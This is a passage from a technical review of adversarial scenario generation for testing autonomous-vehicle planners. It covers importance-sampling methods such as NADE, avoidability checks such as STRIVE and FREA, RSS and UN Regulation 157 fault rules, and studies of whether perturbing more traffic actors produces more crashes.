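where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is an average over ordinary traffic. Small weights on crashes reduce it. If every crash needs both dangerous actions, a test that makes each action 50 times likelier needs about 2,500 times fewer runs than ordinary traffic. The trouble comes when a crash needs only one of them.

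Suppose that a vehicle has a 1% chance of taking a dangerous action in traffic, and the tester raises this to 50%. The weight is then 0.02 if the vehicle takes the action and 1.98 if it doesn't. If only a van's action can cause a crash, altering the van alone makes the test 50 times more efficient than testing in ordinary traffic. If the tester also alters a nearby taxi, a crash has a weight of 0.0004 when the taxi takes its dangerous action and 0.0396 when it doesn't. Half the crashes now add almost nothing to the estimate, so the result depends on chance variation in the other half. Each irrelevant adversary like the taxi nearly doubles the number of tests needed, and with six of them the test is less efficient than testing in ordinary traffic.

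Feng, Yan and colleagues use a general version of this result:

$$\sigma^2\ge P(A)^2\Big\{\exp\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^{*}\,\|\,q)\big]-1\Big\}$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the ideal way to sample, which would give zero variance, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the tester's choice $q$ is from it. Each altered action typically adds to that distance, so the distance grows with the number of cars times the number of time steps, and the variance grows exponentially. In NADE, only the adversary's actions at critical moments enter the exponential. But the variance gains an extra term, which is large if crashes also depend heavily on actions the tester left alone. The method is therefore efficient only if its supporters are right that a few actions decide most crashes.

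### Learning how often to attack

Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the fixed mixture with a neural network. The criticality score still picks the adversary and its dangerous manoeuvre. The network chooses only the probability that the adversary carries it out, between 0.001 and 0.999. Its reward is zero if there is no crash, and after a crash it is

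$$r(x)=-\,W_{\pi}(x)\,W_{b}(x)$$

where $W_{\pi}$ is the weight under the policy that the network is learning and $W_b$ is the weight under a separate, fixed policy that generates the training runs. Maximising this reward minimises the variance of the crash estimate. The fixed policy attacks 1% of the time when it has the chance. Feng, Sun and colleagues kept it separate because a network that generates its own training runs can reduce its apparent variance by steering away from crashes that are hard to evaluate. When they tried training that way, the test underestimated the crash rate.

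Crashes are so rare that most training data contains nothing to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning discards every time step at which no available action would noticeably change the chance of a crash. It then joins the remaining steps, so that the reward from a crash passes directly back to the decisions that affected its likelihood. On a two-lane highway, the method discarded 99.78% of time steps. Discarding these steps provably makes the learning signal less noisy without changing its average.

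The table compares the number of tests needed for the same 30% margin of error.

| Driver and road | Ordinary traffic | With adversary | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver, highway (2021) | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 times |
| Learned driver, highway (2021) | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 times |
| Simulated driver, two-lane highway (2023) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated driver, roundabout (2023) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
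| Real car, highway track (2023) | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track (2023) | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on real tracks among virtual vehicles. The team used a simpler traffic model for these tests to save time, so the largest reductions apply to simplified traffic.

Uneven weights increase the number of tests needed even with one adversary at a time. In the two-lane highway simulation, the adversary made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. If every crash had carried the same weight, that number would have fallen by a factor of about 20,000, a reduction nearly ten times as large.

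### Versions that control several vehicles

Both papers by Feng's team call the extension to several simultaneous adversaries straightforward, but neither uses it to estimate a crash rate. The weights are easy to write down, but keeping the variance low is hard.

In a separate experiment, Feng, Sun and colleagues did control several cars, with the simpler aim of causing as many crashes as possible. The network controlled the eight nearest vehicles on a three-lane highway. Each had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, which gives about 1.4 trillion combinations per step. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version learned to raise the crash rate. In one crash, a car ahead cut in, a car behind on the left moved right, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, so the three encircled the ego vehicle. This result weakens the claim that joint attacks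 take too much computation to find, although it doesn't show how often such crashes would happen.

Later work on estimating crash rates continued to use sparse control. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adjusts only critical variables at critical moments, and it combines sampling rules that can come from different surrogate models.

A broader version is *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), in which cars, cyclists and pedestrians can all become adversaries. Each dangerous event has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability matched to crash records. For example, a driver may fail to brake when the car ahead is less than 20 metres away and at least 5 m/s slower. Several such events can happen in one drive. In one run with Autoware, a car cut in and the ego vehicle braked to a stop, then pulled away so cautiously that the car behind ran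 into it. Sun and colleagues give no formula for weighting several adversaries acting at the same moment.

### Why recent tests still steer one car

Keeping the search small matters most when the attacks are used for training, because the planner needs a new attack in every episode. CAT, a method from 2023, does this by altering only one designated adversary. According to *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025), CAT uses a trajectory-prediction model to propose paths for the adversary, then compares them with the ego vehicle's five most recent runs through the scene. It picks the path that would have hit the ego vehicle in the most runs, as early as possible. SEAL draws 32 candidate paths from the same predictor. With 32 paths per adversary, there are 32 options for one adversary, 1,024 combinations for two and 32,768 for three.

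SEAL also alters one adversary, but it scores attacks differently. A neural network predicts how close each path would come to the ego vehicle and how much the ego vehicle would change its behaviour in response, so forcing a swerve counts even without a collision. Unlike CAT's scripted adversary, SEAL's stops following its path shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger and then reacts using short manoeuvres learned from simulated collisions and near misses. Stoler and colleagues report that training against these adversaries improved the ego vehicle's success rate by more than 20% over earlier methods, including on unaltered real scenes.

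The 2026 diffusion generator by Pal and colleagues is not technically limited to one adversary, because its traffic model predicts the nearby vehicles jointly. They still steered a single car, chosen by hand, through two maneuvers in sequence. A car too far ahead to be a threat brakes to close the gap and then cuts in, or cuts in and then brakes.

They tested Diffusion Planner, an existing learned planner, and SSDS-DP, their own variant of it. They selected 25 scenes by hand from a nuPlan validation set of 1,118, using rules about where the cars were. They fixed these rules before testing either planner, but acknowledge that some selection bias is possible.

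| | Diffusion Planner | SSDS-DP |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score, no adversary | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| nuPlan score, one adversary | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| At-fault collisions, no adversary | 4% | 4% |
| At-fault collisions, one adversary | 23% | 26% |
| Time-to-collision check passed, no adversary | 91% | 96% |
| Time-to-collision check passed, one adversary | 87% | 70% |

One adversary was enough to reverse the planners' ranking. With only 25 scenes, each one changes a collision rate by four percentage points, so the difference between the planners' rates means little. The recorded examples are more informative. When the adversary cut in or braked, both planners braked and neither tried to steer around it.

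This observation favours attacks with few adversaries. If a planner never swerves, a second car blocking the next lane doesn't remove an escape the planner would have used. The second car would also hide the weakness, because the tester could no longer tell whether the planner had ignored an open lane or had none to use.

### Tracing the cause and repairing it

After a crash with one adversary, the tester can replay the scene with that actor behaving normally. If the crash disappears, it depended on the altered behaviour. With more adversaries, the tester may have to replay many combinations to find the smallest group that still causes the crash. Excluding the full attack and the unaltered scene, two adversaries give 2 combinations to check, four give 14 and eight give 254.

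A clear cause also makes a fault easier to fix. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran Autoware through about 3,500 simulated drives with a later version of NADE. In a small roundabout, another car edged slightly into the ego vehicle's path as it entered. Autoware replanned its route and got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. The researchers reported the fault, and the developers fixed it. In another run, the ego vehicle stopped in a junction on a green light because its prediction module ignored traffic lights and expected a car facing a red light to keep going.

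The same team also ran short predefined scenarios, and even simple ones exposed basic faults. Autoware crashed in 14 of 46 cases in which a car cut in, and in 26 of 33 in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. In one pedestrian case, the person was 14.7 metres away and the danger was low, but the software braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s². A developer whose planner has faults like these has little reason to search for encirclements yet. The argument is weaker for a planner that already passes such tests, and Liu, Yan and colleagues note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

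### Failures that need a partner

The main objection to these methods is that when a tester chooses one adversary in advance, a second road user can contribute to a failure only by chance. This applies fully to CAT and SEAL, where the scene description specifies the adversary. In the diffusion generator, a background car may end up beside the ego vehicle at a bad moment, but the search is not designed to put it there.

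NADE is less vulnerable because it chooses the adversary again every second. Two of the four crashes that Feng, Yan and colleagues illustrate involve adversaries acting in turn. In one, the ego vehicle changed lanes to avoid a car that was cutting in and hit another car doing the same. But if two actors must act in the same second, NADE controls only one of them, and the other can contribute only by chance. If each dangerous action has a 1% chance in traffic, the two coincide in 1 test out of 10,000. Raising the probability of one action to 50% makes them coincide in 1 test out of 200, and raising both makes it 1 in 4. NADE can therefore find such a failure and weight it correctly, but at these rates a joint attack would find it about 50 times sooner.

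The criticality score also leaves out some partners, because it counts only crashes between the candidate and the ego vehicle. A van gets no score for hiding a pedestrian, and a car that blocks a lane gets one only if the surrogate might hit it. NADE as published in 2021 doesn't test perception. TeraSim can be connected to a simulator that produces sensor data, which makes it possible to test with hidden pedestrians, but Sun and colleagues gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects when they measured its crash rate.

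The eight-car search by Feng, Sun and colleagues is the best suited of these methods to finding failures that require more than one adversary, because it controls several cars with a shared goal. But its reward is the same whether one car or three cause a crash, so the encirclement may not have needed all three cars. Replaying it with each car in turn driving normally would show whether it did. Similar replays of two-car attacks would measure the pair gain, which is the planner's extra loss when a second adversary joins the first.

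## The case for counting only failures a good driver could avoid

A crash in a test reveals a fault in the planner only if different driving would have kept the ego vehicle safe. This condition matters more as the tester adds adversaries, because enough cooperating cars can trap any driver. In a hypothetical example, the ego vehicle has ten safe manoeuvres and each adversary can rule out three. Four adversaries that choose at random leave 2.4 manoeuvres open on average, but four that coordinate can rule out all ten.

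A search for crashes also tends to produce situations where no driver could avoid one, because these make every planner crash, not just the few with a particular subtle weakness. Supporters of this view accept joint attacks but judge them by the avoidable crashes they produce.

Unavoidable crashes are also poor training material. Mei, Nie and colleagues point out in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) that a planner that cannot avoid a crash receives a large penalty whatever it does. The penalty doesn't show which action was better, and the planner may learn to drive too cautiously everywhere.

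### STRIVE: cause a crash, then look for a way out

Rempe, Philion and colleagues introduced STRIVE in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021; presented at CVPR 2022). The system makes a planner crash, then searches for a path that would have avoided the crash.

STRIVE adjusts every car in the scene at once, using a learned traffic model that represents each car's future as 32 numbers. A decoder turns these numbers into motion step by step, accounting for the other cars each time, and a bicycle model keeps the motion physically possible. The traffic model also estimates how likely each set of numbers is, given the map and the car's past motion.

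The search starts from eight-second scenes in nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. It keeps the first two seconds and alters the other six. Because STRIVE can't calculate gradients through the planner itself, it includes a stand-in for the ego vehicle in the traffic model and keeps adjusting the stand-in to match what the planner really does. The search then lowers this attack loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\delta_t^i\,\lVert y_t^i-\hat y_t\rVert^2,\qquad \delta_t^i=\frac{e^{-\lVert y_t^i-\hat y_t\rVert}}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s}e^{-\lVert y_s^j-\hat y_s\rVert}}$$

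Here $y_t^i$ is the position of car $i$ at time $t$, and $\hat y_t$ is that of the stand-in. The weight $\delta_t^i$ concentrates the attack on whichever car and moment are closest to a collision, so the tester doesn't need to choose the attacker in advance. A car 2 metres away has about 3,000 times the weight of one 10 metres away.

A second term penalises unlikely behaviour:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\log p(z^i)$$

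where $N$ is the number of cars, $z^i$ is the set of numbers for car $i$, and $w_i$ is the price that the car pays for unusual driving. The price is 1 for a car that is nowhere near a collision and falls to 0.005 for the likeliest attacker. The traffic model learned from recordings without crashes, so an attacker that paid the full price would find it hard to hit anyone. Other terms keep the cars on the road, apart from each other and near their recorded paths.

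Because of the weighting, most of these attacks come from a single car, and the surrounding traffic adjusts to fit. Some involve two cars, as when Rempe and colleagues saw a car ahead brake suddenly, the planner's car brake in response, and a different car hit it from behind.

After finding a crash, STRIVE searches for a plausible path that takes the ego vehicle clear of the other cars while holding those cars close to their attacking trajectories. The path must stay safe for eight seconds instead of six, which rules out escapes that end just before another crash. If the search finds no such path, the tester discards the scene.

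Rempe and colleagues attacked just under 500 scenes in which a crash looked possible. A planner that replays the recorded human path crashed in 43.7% of the scenes, and STRIVE found a way to avoid 82.4% of those crashes. A rule-based planner that reacts to traffic crashed in 27.4% of the scenes, and STRIVE found a way to avoid 86.8% of those crashes.

They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows the results for the rule-based planner, with separate scores for the car that hit it and for the rest of the traffic. Implausibility is higher for behaviour to which the traffic model assigns a lower probability. The third row is the product of the first two.

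| | STRIVE as published | Same price for every car | Same price, and all cars attack at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a crash | 27.4% | 30.5% | 45.9% |
| Crashes with a known escape | 86.8% | 76.1% | 58.1% |
| Scenes with an avoidable crash | 23.8% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Acceleration of colliding car (m/s²) | 1.30 | 1.34 | 2.01 |
| Acceleration of other cars (m/s²) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.07 |
| Implausibility of colliding car | 556 | 110 | 231 |
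| Implausibility of other cars | 365 | 3 | 128 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both versions drop the term that keeps cars near their recorded paths. Letting every car attack raised the crash rate by 15.4 percentage points but raised the rate of avoidable crashes by only 3.5 points. The ego vehicle had no known way to avoid more than three quarters of the extra crashes. The cars that never touched the ego vehicle also accelerated more than twice as hard.

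These figures support the claim that crashes become less avoidable as more cars attack. They are weaker evidence about coordinated attacks, because the cars all rushed at the ego vehicle instead of taking different roles. Factors other than the number of attackers also affect avoidability. In 139 scenes, Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a cruder attack that steers one preselected car without a traffic model. Of the one-car attack's crashes, 73.4% were avoidable, compared with 83.5% of STRIVE's.

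### Limiting the attack while it happens

STRIVE checks for an escape only after the crash. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, used avoidability to restrain the adversaries during the attack. They define the value of a state $s$ as

$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is a way of driving the ego vehicle. The function $h$ is −1 while every other vehicle is beyond a set distance, and a large positive number when one comes closer. If $V(s)$ is zero or less, some way of driving would keep the ego vehicle safe from then on. All the states that meet this condition form the largest feasible region.

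Chen and colleagues trained a network to estimate $V$ from drives by several planners, because drives by a single planner would show only which dangers that planner can escape. They then trained adversaries by reinforcement learning. An adversary earns its usual reward while the ego vehicle stays inside the region. Once the ego vehicle leaves, the adversary earns a reward only for moves that help the ego vehicle return.

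At junctions in CARLA, a driving program named Expert crashed 37.5% of the time against adversaries trained without this limit and 5.0% of the time against adversaries trained with it. But the infeasible ratio, FREA's measure of how much the ego vehicle was outside the region, fell only from 35.6% to 31.1%. In a second town it fell further, from 51.2% to 27.2%. Expert evidently avoided crashing in many states the network had labelled hopeless, partly because the adversaries back off in those states and partly because the network treats coming too close as a failure even without contact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the region shifts with the training settings because they had limited data, and that their adversaries tend to break traffic rules.

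FREA suits joint attacks because its safety condition covers every vehicle, so it can detect when another car has closed an escape lane. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to FREA, uses a traffic model that offers the adversary 3,969 possible moves. Every half-second, the adversary considers the 20 most likely moves and takes the one that brings it closest to the ego vehicle without pushing the ego vehicle out of the feasible region. However, SaFeR's safety condition measures only the distance to that one adversary, so it could approve an attack in which the only escape runs into a third car.

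### Checking whether an escape existed

Searching for an escape path after the crash uses the adversaries' complete trajectories, which no driver could know in advance, so the path can start to dodge before anything has happened. Zeng and colleagues found that when they let the ego vehicle in their own scene generator respond at any time, it left its original course before the attack was visible in 87% of 400 attempts.

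They solved this by holding the ego vehicle on its original course until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible. They also checked the result by having the vehicle brake in its lane, which needs no foresight. Braking avoided the crash in all 284 valid scenes of their main comparison and never required more than 2.0 m/s² of deceleration.

A hindsight search can also miss escapes that exist. Rempe and colleagues ran their rule-based planner with many settings on the crashes for which STRIVE had found no escape. On average, 11.8% of the settings avoided the crash, compared with 29.8% for the crashes where STRIVE had found an escape. Some of the discarded crashes were therefore avoidable, even for a planner that can't change lanes.

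Another weakness is the assumption that the adversaries would have behaved the same way if the ego vehicle had driven differently. In *SafeMVDrive*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) restarted each crash scene, kept the other cars on their paths and let a diffusion model steer the ego vehicle clear. They turned 41 of these narrow escapes into videos and tested UniAD, an end-to-end planner, on them. Its plans led to a collision within three seconds in 30.3% of samples, compared with 0.7% for the original recordings. The escapes prove only that the ego vehicle could avoid these particular trajectories. A reactive adversary might have followed the ego vehicle, and several adversaries could have closed the gap.

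Letting a rule-based expert drive the scene removes the hindsight, because the expert reacts step by step. Mei and colleagues define a scene as solvable if any possible driver could survive it, but they use one rule-based expert to decide which scenes to steer their generator toward. A better driver might have survived a scene in which the expert crashes, so this check discards some avoidable failures. If the expert has information that the planner lacks, such as the position of a pedestrian behind a van, the check also keeps some failures that the planner could not have avoided.

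Reachable-set analysis considers every manoeuvre at once. Let $R_k$ be the set of states that the ego vehicle can safely reach by step $k$, and let $O_k$ be the states in which it would hit something or leave the road. Then

$$R_{k+1}=\mathrm{Reach}(R_k)\setminus O_{k+1}$$

where $\mathrm{Reach}$ gives every state that the brakes, engine and steering allow one step later. If the set becomes empty, the crash was unavoidable. Exact sets are usually too slow to compute, so most programs approximate them. A set that is too large can contain escapes that don't exist, and one that is too small can miss real ones. Even an exact set includes feats such as a full-force swerve through a gap barely wider than the car.

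Whether a failure was avoidable also depends on whether the adversaries are assumed to react to the ego vehicle. If they follow a fixed script, the failure was avoidable as long as one safe path existed, but if they react, the ego vehicle needs a strategy that stays safe whatever they do. Hardly any position in busy traffic allows such a strategy against several cooperating cars, so a worst-case analysis would classify almost every failure under joint attack as unavoidable.

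### Fault rules for several road users

Fault rules judge the planner by how a careful driver ought to behave, whether or not some extraordinary manoeuvre would have worked. The best known are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Under RSS, a car must stay far enough behind the one ahead to stop in time even if that car brakes hard:

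$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$, and afterwards it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. For two cars at 15 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ seconds, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s², the distance is 25.7 metres. If another car cuts into that gap, the ego vehicle must brake once its response time has passed. If it does so and they still collide, the car that cut in is to blame.

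Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) compares vehicles in pairs, so an ego vehicle facing several adversaries has to follow the rules for every pair at once. Under these rules, the planner is not at fault in many encirclements, because it only has to brake for the car ahead, and the car behind is responsible for its own distance. RSS also requires caution where something blocks the view, such as a van hiding a pedestrian. But it doesn't require drivers to keep an escape lane, so a planner that held its speed while the lane beside it closed would not be at fault.

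Regulators use a related standard. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". ISO 34502, an international standard for test scenarios, builds on the same idea. A collision is preventable if a careful and competent human driver would have avoided it. For a slower car cutting in, the 2021 text of the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and

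$$\text{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

where TTC is the time-to-collision in seconds as the car enters the lane, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in m/s. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the system must cope with any gap longer than 5.1 metres.

This formula describes one intruding car, and it is harder to judge what is foreseeable when there are two. Independent dangerous moves rarely coincide, but a large fleet would encounter the combination regularly, so a regulator has to decide whether it counts as foreseeable.

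In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built an attack generator, CARS, around the UN standard. They count a crash against the planner only if a model of a careful driver avoids it when facing the same adversary trajectory. Their three driver models are the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) from Regulation 157, a Japanese model (CC-JP), and one that follows RSS. The table shows the share of crashes that each model driver avoided. SafeSim is a diffusion-based attack, and Bezier-CAT is a simple interception rule modelled on CAT.

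| Source of the crashes | FSM | CC-JP | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| CARS, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| CARS, roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

The figures for STRIVE are far below the 82% to 87% that Rempe and colleagues reported. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of an escape. STRIVE's search allowed steering and hindsight, whereas these model drivers stay on the recorded path and can only brake, after a reaction delay. Xiao and colleagues also attacked a different planner, and the adversaries in their STRIVE scenes broke limits on acceleration or jerk in 36% of time steps.

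The choice of model driver matters even for CARS. On city streets, all three models avoided 73.8% of its crashes, no model avoided another 2.2%, and the models disagreed about the remaining 24%. At roundabouts, where steering matters more, the shares were much lower.

A model driver that only brakes is poorly suited to assessing joint attacks, because its result is the same whether or not a second adversary blocks the neighbouring lane. CARS uses one adversary at a time. Xiao and colleagues write that conflicts with several actors will need new model drivers, and that generators should adopt explicit standards as regulation moves beyond lane keeping.

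### When the clock starts

The main objection to counting only avoidable failures is that whether a crash is avoidable depends on when the driver may begin to respond. A crash can be unavoidable in the last second but easy to avoid five seconds earlier. If the adversaries are scripted, a crash that is avoidable from one moment is also avoidable from any earlier moment, because the driver can drive as before until the later moment and then respond. Moving the start back far enough makes almost any crash avoidable, since the driver could have driven very slowly or never entered the junction.

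Existing tests start the clock at very different times. Rempe and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues allow a response from the beginning of the altered scene. Zeng and colleagues wait until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible, which for a braking car means a deceleration above 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) considers only the last two seconds before impact. It classes a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled instant, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of room to one side or a clear distance ahead greater than

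$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2\times 6.5}+1.5$$

At 15 m/s this is 18.8 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time, and even 0.3 seconds would add 4.5 metres. *Teach-to-Crash* calls the result weak evidence that the planner has a correctable fault.

Tests with a late start can still find many failures, at least with one attacker. Zeng and colleagues made their scenes harder by requiring that stopping behind the braking car take more than 4 m/s² of deceleration from the moment the ego vehicle could first respond. On 64 city scenes where failure remained avoidable, the failure rate of Flow Planner, a learned planner, rose from 13% in the milder version of the same scenes to 42% in the harder one. Diffusion Planner's rate rose from 8% to 11%. On 82 scenes from a second collection, Flow Planner's rate rose from 14% to 57% and Diffusion Planner's from 9% to 28%.

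Choosing when the attack starts is harder for joint attacks because the road users can begin acting at different times. Suppose a van stops at the kerb and a pedestrian steps out from behind it four seconds later. Slowing down when the van stopped would have prevented the crash, but if the clock starts when the pedestrian steps out, the crash may be unavoidable. Zeng and colleagues' scenario language can describe an extra car that blocks the escape lane, but their definition of the start depends on a single attacker, and all their experiments have only one.

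Supporters can reply that a good model driver takes precautions. FSM, for example, starts braking gently before a crash is imminent, when the ego vehicle could not stop if the car ahead braked hard. Extending such caution to every parked van and every car alongside would slow traffic, and Mei and colleagues treat overly conservative driving as a defect in itself. But a planner's sensors can cover all directions at once, so it may be reasonable to expect it to anticipate more than a careful human would.

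A tester can measure the last moment at which the ego vehicle could still escape, rather than only judging whether the crash was avoidable. *RiskStage* (2026) describes a generator that samples start times for the escape between the adversary's first move and the crash. For each one, it checks whether the ego vehicle could still avoid both the adversary and the surrounding traffic, and it records the last start time that works. For a joint attack, a tester could compare this time with and without the second adversary. In the 15 m/s example, the second car makes it only 0.18 seconds earlier, but that moves it from just after the pedestrian appears to just before.

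## Whether perturbing more actors causes more failures

Several teams have tested whether the collision rate rises with the number of adversaries, as supporters of joint attacks expect, and their results differ. The rate rose in some tests, while in others it levelled off, peaked at two or four adversaries, or fell. Much of this disagreement comes from how each team searched for attacks, so the number of crashes found is a poor guide to the number that exist.

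### An early test with one to five actors

In 2021 Wang and colleagues used AdvSim to attack the P3 planner by altering between one and five actors. They took the six seconds of each recorded city drive in which the ego vehicle had the most potential conflicts with other traffic. P3 planned only once per test, in open loop.

AdvSim altered the actors nearest to the ego vehicle first, and sampled 200,000 trajectories for each actor it altered. A bicycle model limited each actor to accelerations of 2 m/s², but the actor could start several metres from its recorded position and up to 5 m/s faster or slower than recorded. AdvSim discarded trajectories that left the road or broke its rules against collisions. Bayesian optimisation then proposed changes, and the program replaced each proposal with the nearest remaining trajectory before running the planner. The first 20 of the 75 runs only gave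 the optimiser a starting sample.

| Altered actors | Collision rate | Distance from human path after 5 s (m) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Forecast score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 4.74 | 3.09 | 48.6 |
| 1 | 32.0% | 6.63 | 3.18 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 33.5% | 7.21 | 3.28 | 42.1 |
| 3 | 30.6% | 7.10 | 3.38 | 39.2 |
| 4 | 28.4% | 7.36 | 3.73 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 26.9% | 7.86 | 4.62 | 30.5 |

The forecast score measures how well P3 predicted which areas other road users would occupy five seconds later, where 100 is perfect. As the number of perturbed actors rose from one to five, the score fell by a third, and P3's plans moved further from the human driver's path and swerved harder. But the collision rate fell beyond two actors. The other measures don't prove that P3 drove worse, because a sensible path may differ from the human's once five cars have moved, and a hard swerve may avoid a collision.

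Attacks on a single actor had already caused collisions with bystanders. In one run, a planner trained to imitate human drivers avoided a car changing lanes at high speed but hit the unaltered car in front. In another, a different planner hit a vehicle and two hidden pedestrians at a crossroads. In such cases, ordinary traffic already helped cause the collisions, which left less for a second adversary to add.

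### Why a bigger attack can find fewer crashes

Adding actors cannot lower the worst possible loss as long as the extra actors may keep their recorded paths, so the fall from 33.5% to 26.9% doesn't mean that P3 was safer against five actors. If the worst loss appears to fall as actors are added, either the search missed a better attack or the tester's set of trajectories excluded it.

Both could have happened in AdvSim. Wang and colleagues sampled trajectories at random and don't mention including each actor's recorded one. If they left it out, every altered actor had to depart from its recorded trajectory, even when that didn't help the attack. They suggest that the limited sample was part of the problem, because plausible combinations of trajectories are harder to find with several actors.

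An invented example shows how quickly the chance of a usable attack can fall as actors are added. Suppose each sampled trajectory has a 0.6 chance of being admissible, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are admissible is then 0.36 for two actors and 0.08 for five. Out of 75 random attempts, a search with one actor would get about 45 usable attacks, and a search with five would get about six. The actors must also avoid each other, and with five actors there are ten pairs that could collide.

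Other results from AdvSim confirm that the search made a large difference. With one altered actor, the collision rate ranged from 14.6% to 28.5% depending on the search method, a range twice as wide as the difference between one and five actors. P3 crashed in only 6.8% to 14.0% of the scenes that Wang and colleagues had generated against three other planners, compared with 8.5% in unaltered traffic. Moving an actor did little harm unless the search had found a weakness in the planner being tested.

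The worst-case argument also applies to the loss, not the collision rate. The loss rewarded both collisions and distance from the human's path, so a five-actor attack could score higher by pushing the plan further off course without causing a crash. In a test with one actor, optimising only the distance produced plans that ended 7.06 metres from the human's position and collided in 14.8% of scenes. Optimising only the collision term produced plans that ended 5.31 metres away and collided in 30.6%. The five-actor search may therefore have achieved a higher loss while the collision rate fell.

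AdvSim also cannot block every safe path, however many actors it alters, because it always keeps the human driver's path clear. Extra actors can still hide other road users or make the planner's forecasts wrong.

### How much could be chance

Wang and colleagues used their 409 validation scenes unless they stated otherwise, and they name no other set for this comparison. For a collision rate of 32%, the standard error is

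$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32\times0.68}{409}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The rise from one actor to two is 1.5 points, or about six scenes, and could easily be chance. The fall from one actor to five is 5.1 points, or about 21 scenes. If the tests had used separate sets of scenes, this would be 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive but weak.

Both attacks used the same scenes, so a better test would count the scenes whose outcome changed. If the five-actor attack missed 21 of the single-actor crashes and caused no new ones, the decline was almost certainly real, but if it missed 100 and caused 79 new ones, the decline could be chance. Those 79 would also interest supporters of joint attacks, because the single-actor search had found no crash in those scenes. Wang and colleagues published only the totals, so the five-actor attack may have found many new failures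 despite its lower collision rate.

The single-actor collision rate is uncertain because it is 32.0% in the table above but 28.5% in the comparison of search methods, although the planner, the search method and the other planning measures match. Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap, which is larger than the difference between any two neighbouring rows from one actor to five. If the single-actor rate were 28.5%, perturbing either two or three actors would appear to increase the collision rate.

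Finally, P3 was tested open-loop, so it could not correct its plan. Open-loop results can be misleading. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), training on one set of adversarial scenes gave the planner DiffusionDrive its lowest open-loop collision rate, but its closed-loop rate was 38.8%, compared with 37.5% before the extra training.

### Equal computing time is not equal search

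Hanselmann and colleagues ran a closed-loop comparison in 2022. They attacked AIM-BEV, a planner that receives the true positions of other cars, on 80 routes in the CARLA simulator. Each search had 180 seconds on one graphics processor. The table gives the share of routes on which the search found a valid collision.

| Search method | One adversary | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% |
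| KING with the full gradient | 78.8% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% |

KING's decline is six routes out of 80, which could be chance. Most of the black-box searches did best with two adversaries. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest that a second car makes it easier to find one that can reach the ego vehicle, while four cars are harder to keep on the road and away from each other. With four adversaries, the search must avoid collisions within six pairs of cars.

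The equal time limit also allowed fewer attempts with four adversaries, even though the search then had four times as many values to set. One round of Bayesian optimisation took 1.46 seconds with one adversary and 2.06 seconds with four, so the limit allowed about 123 rounds with one adversary and 87 with four.

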